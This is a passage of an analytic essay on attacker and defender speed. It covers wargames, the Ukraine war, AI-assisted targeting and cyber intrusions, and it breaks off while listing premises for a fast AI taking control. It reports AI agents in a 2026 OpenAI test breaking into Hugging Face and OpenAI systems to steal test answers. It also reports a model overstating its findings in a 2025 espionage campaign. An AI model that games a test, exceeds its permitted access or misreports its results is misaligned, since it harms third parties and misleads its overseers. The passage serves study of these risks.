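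Nobody flew these missions. If aircraft need 90 minutes to reach the target, cutting planning from sixteen minutes to eight seconds shortens the response by 15 percent, from 106 minutes to about 90. A staff that has to replan ten times in an evening would gain much more.

### What a game leaves out

Most of these games make a quick decision worth more than it would be in war. A StarCraft player's tanks move as soon as he clicks, never run out of fuel and never misunderstand an order. Deciding therefore takes up a large part of the reaction time, while in the 1940 campaign the French 3rd Armored Division needed hours just to refuel. The games may also understate how much a machine's speed could matter, because their designers deliberately kept the machines close to human reaction times. None of them shows what a competent player a thousand times faster than its opponent would do in a contest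 it had fully learned.

The goals are also known and fixed. A Dota 2 team loses the game when it loses its main building. In war, a government may keep fighting after it loses its capital, and an attacker that planned only to take the capital then needs a new plan.

Games also keep the losing side from changing the contest. The 3,140 Dota 2 games that people abandoned counted as defeats, which is fair in a sport, but elsewhere leaving can be a good defense. A bank whose computers are under attack can disconnect them and serve customers on paper, slowly and at some cost. An attacker that was winning inside the network then has no opponent there.

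Dota 2's publisher changed the game's rules from time to time by releasing new versions. OpenAI's engineers altered their program, OpenAI Five, more than twenty times in ten months to keep up with those versions and with their own redesigns, and moved it to the game version used against OG only eight days before the match. Training a new program from scratch took two months, even with the final setup ready. These small rule changes didn't keep the human players from losing, though OpenAI Five needed a team of engineers and a great deal of computing power to adapt to them. Newer systems can read a new rule and try to follow it without retraining, which probably shortens the delay in adapting, but people can also make much bigger changes than a game publisher would.

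After OpenAI Five had won the first two games of the August match, OpenAI (2018) let the audience choose the program's characters for the third. The audience picked a combination that it thought the program would play badly, and the human team won. A single game is weak evidence, and the audience handicapped the program without giving the human team anything new. But the same players had just lost twice, and they had become no faster.

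## Ukraine and other wars since 2022

In the games, the losing side could not get new weapons or change the rules, but the armies fighting in Ukraine have done both. They also watch each other more closely than earlier armies could. In 1940 a French general could lose a day responding to hundreds of German tanks that were somewhere else. Satellites and cheap drones make that mistake much less likely, so attackers should find it harder to mass troops and achieve surprise. Four operations since 2022 test whether speed and concentration still work.

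### Kyiv, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and meant to take Kyiv, the capital, within days. Satellites had shown its troops gathering for months, yet the Ukrainian command misjudged where they would strike hardest. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a 2022 study for the British defense institute RUSI, the Ukrainian general Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi writes that Ukrainian planners counted too few Russian soldiers north of Kyiv to take the city, and that intercepted conversations showed those soldiers didn't expect to fight. The planners concluded that the force was a decoy and kept about half of their maneuver brigades in Donbas, in the east. They ordered troops toward Kyiv only about seven hours before the invasion, and many were not yet in position when it began. On the main route to the capital, the Russians outnumbered the defenders 12 to 1.

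The secrecy also hurt the Russians. Most of their units got their orders a day before the attack, so they set off short of fuel and ammunition, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. Their orders named places and times but not the purpose, the opposite of mission tactics.

By the third day, Russian commanders could see that their plan had gone badly wrong. Within a week Ukraine had formed new battalions from reservists, military cadets and their teachers. It also used dams to raise the Irpin, a small river in front of Kyiv, by at least half a meter, which made it a serious obstacle. The Russians reached the suburbs, about 100 kilometers from the border, but their generals needed most of March to work out where their own units were. The Russians withdrew after about five weeks.

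Russia had surprise and superior numbers at Kyiv, but it lost largely because its own troops fell into the confusion that Boyd wanted to inflict on an enemy. *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly blames poor planning, supply problems and low readiness. These failings had little to do with drones, so Kyiv is weak evidence that surveillance has made fast attacks impossible.

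### Kharkiv, 2022, and the south, 2023

On 29 August 2022 Ukraine attacked toward the southern city of Kherson. Its leaders had talked about the plan so openly that the Russians had moved troops south and dug three defense lines. On 6 September Ukraine also attacked near Kharkiv, in the northeast, where few Russian troops were left. It advanced about 70 kilometers within a week, and the Russian force there collapsed. Toroi, in *Dissecting Deception Operations*, estimates that Ukraine recaptured around 3,000 square kilometers and attributes this to false signs of an attack on Kherson.

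But the attack on Kherson was real, and Ukraine's leaders had given it priority. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024) also reports that the Russians saw the buildup near Kharkiv but had no troops left to send. According to the paper, only the timing surprised them. Attacking in both places was close to Liddell Hart's advice to threaten two objectives at once, and it worked because Russia had too few troops to defend both.

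Russia's most important response came too late to change the battle but in time to affect the rest of the war. Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilization 15 days after Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive began. Russia then withdrew its troops across the Dnipro River, which became a barrier, and fortified the south.

Ukraine's plan for its 2023 counteroffensive relied on tempo. Twelve brigades would break through on a 30-kilometer front and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days. Russia had about 105,000 troops available for the sector, and a slower attack would eventually have met them all. Watling and colleagues report that an attack at the planned pace would have met only about 31,500, or 30 percent.

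Ukraine had almost no chance of surprise. Its officials and foreign partners had talked about a spring offensive since December, secret American documents had leaked, and so few brigades had proper equipment that Russia needed to track only a handful. Ukraine's partners took almost three months to agree on what to send. Meanwhile, Russia did most of its reacting before the attack began, building three defense lines over a depth of about 30 kilometers and storing 35 days' worth of shells near its guns.

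On the first night, Ukrainian units ran into their own side's obstacles and fired on one another. The main assault started in daylight, about three hours after the opening bombardment. Columns of vehicles entered narrow lanes through the minefields. When the first vehicle broke down or was hit, those behind it could not turn around without driving onto mines, and Russian artillery fired on the whole column. By autumn Ukraine had advanced about 10 kilometers at the deepest point, and Russia still held Tokmak.

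According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, the U.S. military blamed Kyiv for spreading its forces over three fronts, while Ukrainian officials blamed scarce and late weapons. Watling and colleagues accept both explanations. They wrote their report with the Ukrainian General Staff and say it is not impartial, but they blame Ukraine's planners for the most serious error. When the brigades proved too weak for the original plan, the planners hoped a hard first blow would make the Russians panic, as they had at Kharkiv. The planners had done little to work out what would cause panic, and the Russian line held.

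### Kursk, 2024

On 6 August 2024 Ukraine sent several thousand troops into Russia's Kursk region. Few people knew about the plan, and Russia had left that part of the border mostly to conscripts and border guards. Within about two weeks Ukraine held roughly 1,000 square kilometers and had advanced up to 30 kilometers. Toroi argues that on a battlefield full of sensors an army must hide its intentions, because it can no longer hide its forces. Kursk fits this argument well, since troops gathered near a border could be there to defend it.

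Russia needed about five weeks to launch its first large counterattack against Ukraine's August 2024 incursion into Kursk. Ukraine had hoped to draw Russian troops away from Donbas, but the Russian offensive there continued. North Korea later sent around 11,000 soldiers to help Russia. By early 2025, Russian drones were attacking nearly everything on the main supply road into the captured area, and in March Ukraine abandoned Sudzha, the main town it had captured.

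The defender's response means something different in each case, so the times in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Operation | What surprised the defender | Depth gained | Defender's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, 2022 | Location of the main effort | About 100 km | New battalions within a week | Russia withdrew after five weeks |
| Kharkiv, 2022 | Timing | About 70 km | Mobilization announced after 15 days | Ukraine kept most of its gains |
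| South, 2023 | Almost nothing | About 10 km | Defenses ready beforehand | No breakthrough |
| Kursk, 2024 | Nearly everything | About 30 km | Large counterattack after five weeks | Ukraine lost almost all of it by spring 2025 |

Attackers advanced far where the defender had few troops, much as in 1940, and satellites didn't prevent this. But none of the four attacks ended the war. At Kursk, Russia responded very slowly, and Ukraine still gained little because Russia could do without everything within 30 kilometers for seven months.

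### The front in 2025 and 2026

Drones later made even the approach to the front dangerous. Estimates vary by sector, but soldiers and analysts generally say the zone where drones attack vehicles and people extended a few kilometers on each side of the line in 2023, and 10 to 20 kilometers by the end of 2025. A truck that enters it in daylight may be destroyed, so troops often get food and ammunition from drones, small ground robots, or people walking at night.

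Attacking groups have shrunk accordingly. In 2023 Ukraine opened its offensive with companies of armored vehicles. By 2025 the Russians often sent two to four soldiers on foot or on motorcycles to slip between Ukrainian positions, applying the method of surfaces and gaps on a very small scale. The survivors were to gather in a cellar or a wood behind those positions. In August 2025 such groups got more than 10 kilometers behind the front near Dobropillia, in Donbas, within days. Tanks, guns and supplies could not follow them through the drone zone, and Ukraine sent in fresh units that cut off or destroyed much of the penetration.

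Infiltration gains ground slowly. Russia took Avdiivka in February 2024 and claimed Pokrovsk, about 40 kilometers away, in December 2025, an average of about 60 meters a day.

The battlefield isn't fully transparent, though. Zabrodskyi reports that Ukraine lost about 90 percent of its drones in the first months of the war. A small quadcopter lasted three flights on average, and only about a third of drone missions succeeded. Both sides now fly many more drones, so they can sustain similar losses and still watch most of the front.

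### How long a new weapon works

The American Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Watling and colleagues report that Russian jamming had cut this to 6 percent by August 2023, little more than a year later, which was worse than ordinary shells.

GMLRS, a guided rocket, lost less of its effectiveness. Russia learned to shoot some of these rockets down and to send whole salvos off course. Ukraine could still hit its targets by adding decoys, jamming, or missiles aimed at Russian radars, but each strike then needed more preparation. So a countermeasure can slow an attacker's tempo even when it doesn't defeat the weapon.

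That same summer, Russia changed its own methods. Watling and Reynolds report in *Stormbreak* that it spread its jammers out instead of concentrating them on a few large vehicles. It also came to rely on fewer, more accurate shells, because Ukraine was threatening the supply lines that heavy bombardment depended on.

Smaller changes happen faster, and soldiers and manufacturers often say the enemy learns to jam a particular drone's radio link within weeks or a few months. From 2024 Russia avoided jamming by using drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, and Ukraine soon built its own. Neither side could jam these drones, so soldiers hung nets over roads and carried shotguns. Outsiders sometimes changed the means of fighting, as when SpaceX blocked Russian units from using its Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometers within days,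 by one count.

When a weapon soon loses its effectiveness, an army gains by introducing it all at once. Suppose a new drone hits 60 percent of the time in its first month of use and loses 10 percentage points every month after that. An army that uses 500 a month for six months gets 1,050 hits from 3,000 drones. If it stockpiles all 3,000 and uses them within one month, it gets 1,800. But it must then keep the drone secret for half a year while its soldiers at the front ask for it, which is hard for a general under pressure.

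### Is maneuver obsolete?

One view is that drones and precise weapons have ended maneuver warfare, or have shown that its supporters always oversold the theory. An attacker must gather troops, move through a few lanes cleared of mines and then supply the troops who get through. A defender who can see this can hit the mine-clearing vehicles first, then the supply trucks. Watling and colleagues describe this sequence in 2023 and conclude that it collapsed the attackers' tempo. Since then the zone drones can reach has widened, so attackers must travel farther before they meet the defender's main force.

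The other view is that the armies in Ukraine lacked the skill and means for maneuver. Watling and colleagues call the original 2023 concept sound, but point out that Ukraine put its experienced soldiers on the defensive and gave the main attack to recruits with brief foreign training. Some brigades had up to five kinds of armored vehicle. The main attacking corps had ten mine-clearing vehicles, which tended to overheat. Better troops sometimes did much better, and in one case 15 Ukrainians drove 88 Russians from a position. Stephen Biddle argued similarly in 2023 that the war looked much like earlier ones, in which attackers broke through shallow defenses and stalled against deep ones.

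Up to 2024, the four cases fit Biddle's argument well. In July 2024, Watling and colleagues judged that new Ukrainian offensives were not viable in the foreseeable future because rebuilding the necessary forces would take so long. Ukraine crossed into Kursk a month later. The attack went well while the defenders were few, but Ukraine failed to hold the ground, which partly supports Watling and colleagues' caution.

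The argument is less convincing for 2025 and 2026. Kyiv and Kharkiv took place before either side had drones by the million, so they can't show what skill would achieve now. No army with strong air power, plenty of mine-clearing equipment and well-trained brigades has attacked a defense like the present one. If one did and also failed, that would be good evidence that skill is not the only problem. Until then, the safer conclusion is that massing forces has become much more dangerous and that a thin defense is still worth attacking. An attacker also has to stop enemy drones from watching its route, which neither side has managed for long over a wide area.

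### AI-assisted targeting

Armies use software to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Zabrodskyi reports that mapping software introduced before the invasion cut Ukrainian artillery's deployment time by 80 percent and the time it needed to destroy an unplanned target by two-thirds. But Watling and colleagues note that in 2023 Ukraine had only about seven GMLRS rockets a day for its whole war effort. With so few, finding an eighth target in seconds instead of hours would have made little difference.

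Israel had far more bombs, so in Gaza the supply of targets mattered more. Aviv Kochavi, its former military chief, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 targets a year there, while an AI system had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli military reported hitting 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day. In 2014 it had hit 5,000 to 6,000 in 51 days, roughly a quarter of that rate. These totals don't measure how many targets software had suggested, since pilots also struck ones that people had found.

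The best-known evidence on errors in AI-assisted targeting comes from the magazine +972, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. They said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, up to about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. Some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

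The faster strikes did not bring a quick political result. The war lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025, and Gaza's health ministry counted more than 67,000 Palestinians killed. Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, but Hamas still governed part of Gaza. Israel's aims were much larger than in 2014, so the war's greater length isn't evidence that faster targeting prolonged it. The war does show that an attacker can keep up a high strike rate for a long time without making the other side give in.

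In the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, U.S. forces reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Their commander confirmed that they used AI tools to sort data and said that people made the final decisions to fire. A strike that day killed more than 100 people at a girls' school in Minab. According to press reports, a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data. It is unclear whether AI played any part.

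The opening strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The government named a successor within two weeks, kept firing missiles, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Oil prices rose worldwide, and the war lasted more than five weeks before a ceasefire in April. Iran couldn't match the speed of the strikes, so it shifted part of the fight to the strait, where its attackers' speed mattered less.

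### Decision advantage and the OODA loop

Many officers hope AI will speed up the work of whole headquarters, as it already does for target lists. Michael Raska, a scholar of military innovation in Singapore, makes this case in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He writes that AI can search drone footage in seconds, while people might need hours. He expects that within two decades automated systems will intercept hypersonic missiles and direct groups of uncrewed aircraft faster than an enemy can respond. Searching footage is only one step of the work, and Raska doesn't measure how much sooner a Ukrainian attack succeeded because of the faster search.

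Raska is more worried in his later paper, *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), where he calls the Super-OODA loop largely theoretical. He fears that commanders will hand over orientation, the step Boyd cared most about, to software whose reasoning they can't inspect. They would then see events through several AI systems of differing reliability, a condition he calls the "digital fog of war."

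Owen Daniels, a defense analyst, argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021) that speed is the wrong thing to measure, because a commander wants to act when it helps most, which may not be the earliest moment. A goalkeeper who dives before the striker has picked a corner lets the striker shoot into the other one. Daniels also doubts that a model of two pilots fits a large organization, where many people decide at different speeds and depend on each other.

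Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, argue, much as Boyd did, that a decision can be out of date before troops carry it out. Deciding more slowly doesn't solve this, since the chance to act may pass. This is a reason to want some speed, but their argument is hard to test because they give no way to measure how well a decision fits the situation.

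The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable. A program might estimate an 80 percent chance that a building contains a command post, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to justify a strike when families live upstairs. An enemy can therefore attack the data and the judgment instead of trying to outpace the program.

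James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, wrote for CSIS that people may stop exercising that judgment. Under stress and time pressure they tend to defer to machines, a habit called automation bias. He also expects generals with a live view of the battlefield to interfere in small decisions. Junior officers would then get less practice at deciding for themselves, which would hurt most when the enemy cuts communications.

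Deception is the most concrete of these dangers, and an example from Ukraine involved no AI. In 2022 Russian planners tended to assume that a strike had succeeded unless they had evidence that it hadn't. According to Zabrodskyi, Ukrainians photographed their bombed hangars, printed the damage on sheets, cleared the rubble, and parked aircraft under the sheets. Russian officers then debated whether the aircraft were coming from underground shelters. A program that judged damage from satellite pictures might make the same mistake at every airfield within a minute. It might also detect the trick sooner if it had been trained to compare the pictures with other evidence.

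Sam White of the U.S. Army War College worries about "predict-act" systems, which act on a forecast without a human decision (White, 2026). He notes that some missile defenses already work this way because people are too slow. As a warning, he cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped erase roughly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. Two nuclear powers with automated responses could slide into war in a similar way. A 2020 wargame by the research organization RAND, cited by Daniels, provides a little evidence for this. Machine decisions sped up escalation, and the machines responded worse than people to signals meant to calm the crisis. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single game whose players knew that nobody would die.

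White's remedy is to set in advance how confident a system must be before it acts, with a stricter threshold in a tense peace than under attack. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand. If an attack comes once in ten years, about four in five alarms will be false. In a city that comes under rocket fire every day, nearly every alarm will be real. The same automatic response would be sensible in the city and reckless on a quiet border, even though the system is equally fast and accurate in both places.

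## How fast attackers and defenders act in cyber operations

Computers record most events to the second, so break-ins to computer networks leave better evidence of timing than battles do. Investigators can often work out when an intruder got in, when it reached other machines, when somebody noticed and when the defenders shut it out. From these times they can estimate F, the attacker's time to finish, and R, the defender's reaction time. But most of the data comes from companies that sell security services, which see only the break-ins that somebody noticed and asked them to investigate.

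### Exploiting a flaw

Many attacks start with a flaw in a program, such as one that lets strangers run commands on a mail server. The program's maker eventually releases a patch, which customers then have to install. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measures the time from the patch's release to attackers' first use of the flaw. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) puts the mean for 2025 at about −7 days, meaning that attackers, on average, first used a flaw about a week before its patch was released.

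A negative mean time from patch to exploitation is good evidence that some attackers get in before any patch exists, but much weaker evidence about how long a typical company has to install one. Suppose attackers exploited three flaws 70 days before the patch and seven others 20 days after it. The mean is −7 days, yet defenders had almost three weeks to patch seven of the ten flaws. The mean also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited.

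### Spreading from the first machine

An intruder usually starts with one computer or one employee's account, which is seldom worth much. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from this first access until the intruder reaches another machine or gains higher access rights. *Machine Speed is a lie*, a MalwareTech article by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, reports that CrowdStrike's average for criminal attacks in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Breakout is an early step, and the attacker may still need hours or days to reach its goal.

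Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures the time between one criminal group gaining access to a network and passing that access to another group. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to break in and then look for a buyer, but now it often installs its partner's tools during the break-in. The handoff is faster because the groups arrange it beforehand, not because they make decisions faster.

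The criminals have made the decision in advance, as an army does with standing orders. The second group can use its access whenever it likes, so the damage may still come days later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 percent in 2022.

### Noticing the intruder

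Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before the victim finds out. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Korean IT workers who took jobs at foreign companies. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program, lasted 393 days on average. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so in a typical BRICKSTORM case they would have lost the logs from the first ten months before anyone looked for them.

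The median time before an intrusion was discovered was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a short news summary. The roughly tenfold fall since then overstates how much faster defenders notice intruders, because part of it comes from ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals have to announce themselves to demand money for unlocking them. In 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44 percent of ransomware cases and 14 percent of all cases.

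For example, suppose a firm investigates ten espionage cases, each found after 120 days, and five ransomware cases, each ending in a ransom note after 5 days. The median is 120 days. The next year the firm investigates ten espionage cases and fifteen ransomware cases, with the same times. The median falls to 5 days, although no defender has become faster. When a ransom note ends the count, dwell time also measures how long the criminals took to finish rather than the defender's speed, so it is closer to F than to R.

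The mix of cases seems to have moved the other way in 2025, when the median rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers. The share of victims who first found the evidence themselves also rose that year, from 43 to 52 percent. So defenders may have become better at noticing intruders even though the median, the best-known measure of this, got worse.

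### Repairing the damage

Mandiant's headline figures cover only the time until an intrusion is discovered. Repair is harder to time because people disagree about when it is complete. A company may remove the intruder on Monday, change the stolen passwords on Thursday, and recover its files the following month.

When CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, started its list of exploited flaws in 2021, it generally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a new one. If those two weeks began the day the patch came out, an agency that finished on the last day would be 21 days behind the average attacker in Mandiant's data.

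Hutchins describes what happens inside a company after an alarm. The security operations center, the team that watches for alarms, checks that the alarm is real and then declares an incident. In many companies this team has no authority to disconnect machines or cancel accounts. Other departments discuss what to do, because canceling a stolen account may also stop a payroll program that uses it. The whole process can take days, while criminals move from the first compromised machine to others in half an hour.

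If an alarm appears after 1 minute, the team takes 19 minutes to check it, managers take 3 hours to agree on a response, and the response takes 30 minutes, then R is 3 hours 50 minutes. If a program checked the alarm instantly, R would fall only to 3 hours 31 minutes, about seven times the average breakout time. Hutchins similarly notes that if the response alone takes 30 minutes, an average criminal, with a breakout time of 29 minutes, wins even against a team that checks alarms instantly.

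### A simulated attack in 32 steps

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), and results were still improving at that limit. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

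The increase from 3 successes to 6 could be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by that much in that direction nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulated network that the older one had failed to solve, so at least part of the gain is probably real.

In a long chain of steps, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the whole chain 30 percent of the time would succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time. Raising that per-step rate to a little over 98 percent would double its completion rate to 60 percent.

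The same arithmetic works in a defender's favor. If a defender has only a 2 percent chance of catching and expelling the intruder at each step, the intruder's success rate over 32 steps falls by almost half, from 30 percent to about 16, or from 60 to about 31. Nobody was watching AISI's network, it had no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

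The test also can't provide a value for F, because AISI published no timings for the model, as Hutchins points out. The 20 hours are an estimate of how long the work would take people, so the test measures how long a chain of tasks a model can complete. It doesn't show that a model does 20 hours of work in a few minutes.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives times for a real operation. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations. The group targeted about 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

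People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, the model spent two to six hours going through a stolen database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

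At its peak the model made several requests per second, but each stage still took hours. The larger gain was probably in the number of targets. The two examples add up to at most about ten hours of the model's time and half an hour of a person's per target. At that rate, one operator could supervise 16 targets in an eight-hour day if approvals were the only human work. This estimate is generous because the model often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the group had to check everything.

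Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and warning the affected organizations. It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after first noticing the activity. The company doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the attackers went unnoticed. It also knows only how the group used Claude, and it sells AI tools for defense. These are reasons to be cautious about its larger claims, though it had little to gain from admitting that its model fabricated results.

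The campaign is unusual because the company that could stop the attackers was not one of their targets. A bank might need weeks to find an intruder in its network, but Anthropic could cut off the intruder's access to its AI model by closing an account. It couldn't have done so if the group had run an open model on its own computers.

### Is "machine speed" a sales claim?

Hutchins became well known in 2017, when he stopped WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and encrypted files. He argues that security companies talk about attackers moving at "machine speed" because they want to sell AI products. Attacks have run without any human operator for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm reached a tenth of the internet in less than a day. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, which would turn one infected machine into a thousand in a minute and a half.

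Language models are slow compared with a simple script, which does its work in a fraction of a second. Hutchins's MalwareTech article puts the speed of the best models at 30 to 400 tokens per second, so a model would need 20 seconds to four and a half minutes just to process a text as long as that article. Hutchins says most criminals also have no interest in AI, because they can buy what they need from other criminals for less. He calculates that the April result in AISI's test would have cost about $8,000 to $42,000 per successful attack, on a network that nobody was defending. At the same price per attempt, the newer model's 6 successes in 10 would halve the cost per success.

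CrowdStrike's figures also fit his argument. Average breakout times fell steadily from 2021 to 2025, and the decline began before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. AI may have helped to continue the trend, but the figures alone aren't evidence that it did. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year in which AI caused breaches, and blames human and organizational failures for the vast majority of them.

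The comparison with worms is less convincing. A worm is fast because it uses the same method on every machine. A targeted attack is slowed by a person working out what to try next, so a language model only has to be faster than that person to speed it up. But Hutchins believes most networks are so similar that a short script could choose the next step, and that criminals haven't written one because they already succeed often enough. He may be right, but that isn't reassuring, because breakout times could then fall sharply without any progress in AI.

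Skeptics also note, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that GPT-5.5's release didn't lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about what would happen if many criminals learned to use such models well. Hutchins himself expects that AI-run defense teams might fail in that case.

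He would rather avoid a race with the attacker. Companies can store passwords where an intruder can't read them and block unnecessary connections between employees' computers. For alarms that are almost never false, he recommends automatically disconnecting the machine and locking the account before anyone discusses the alarm.

Whether an automatic lock is sensible depends on how often the alarm is false. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each false alarm locks one of them out for half an hour. With four false alarms a week, the company loses 104 working hours a year. A ransomware attack that stops all work for three days loses it 48,000 hours, so the lock saves more time than it loses even if it prevents only one such attack in 400 years. With 4,000 false alarms a week, the company would lose 104,000 hours a year, more than it would lose in two ransomware attacks.

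### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running in a test at OpenAI, which was unaware of their actions. The table gives the dates for this break-in, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

| 2026 | Start | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure | Containment |
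|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | 13 July |
| OpenAI's own systems | 8 July | 19 July | 19 July | 21 July | From 19 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by OpenAI | | 10 September, to the government | |

Some of these dates are approximate. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9–13 July, which probably includes preparations outside Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, dates the attack to 11 July and says that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it.

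*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that once the agents could run their own code at Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to gain full control of several groups of servers. They wanted the answers to the test they were taking, and OpenAI (2026) says they got them from Hugging Face's database. For that narrow goal, F was smaller than R. But Hugging Face lost much less than it could have. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the models and data that the public uses.

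Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Spread evenly over two to four days, that is one every 10 to 20 seconds. An experienced person typing commands might manage that rate for an hour, but not for a whole weekend. The SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable machine in the world in the time the agents took for about sixty actions. The attack was therefore slow for an automated one, as Hutchins's argument would suggest, but the agents discovered new weaknesses as they went, whereas an ordinary worm can exploit only those its author programmed it to use. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the operator's speed and autonomy are new but its moves are familiar, so old precautions still apply, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

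Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alarms, and the combination of several signals revealed the break-in. Other models then analyzed the intruder's actions in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers.

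As one of its repairs, Hugging Face changed its alarms so that a serious one calls a person within minutes on any day of the week. Alarms presumably had not always done this before, and the attack came on a weekend, which suggests that time was lost between automatic detection and a person learning of it. The change shortens that part of R and costs very little compared with a faster model.

OpenAI took longer to recognize its own part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July OpenAI identified the intrusion into its own systems, which had been going on since 8 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the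 two intrusions were part of the same incident.

For seven days after the attack ended, one company had the record of what the agents did at Hugging Face, another had the agents, and nobody had connected the two. To do that, the companies needed to exchange a list of credentials, not use more computing power, and the exchange could be done by email once somebody knew whom to write to. The delay didn't make the damage at Hugging Face worse, because the company had shut the intruder out without knowing who it was. But a defender who has to stop an attack at its source must find the source first, and here that took about a week longer than stopping the attack at the victim.

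The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Detailed explanations came on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report that day, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on a single week of July. People therefore spent more than six weeks explaining what the agents had done in a few days.

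The Medicare case was slower still. The access took place on 18 June, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. At least ten days passed between OpenAI finding out and the government hearing. Sending the news takes minutes, so nearly all of that time must have gone on establishing the facts and deciding whom to tell.

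## Could a fast AI attacker leave defenders no time to respond?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got the test answers they wanted before anyone stopped them, but the company kept its staff, its machines and its customers. An attacker that wanted to take control away from people would need far more than the contents of a database. The argument that a fast AI could manage this before people responded has five premises:

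1. The AI thinks faster than people do and runs in many copies.
2. It chooses when and where to strike.
3. It prepares without anyone noticing.
4. The open phase of the attack is short.
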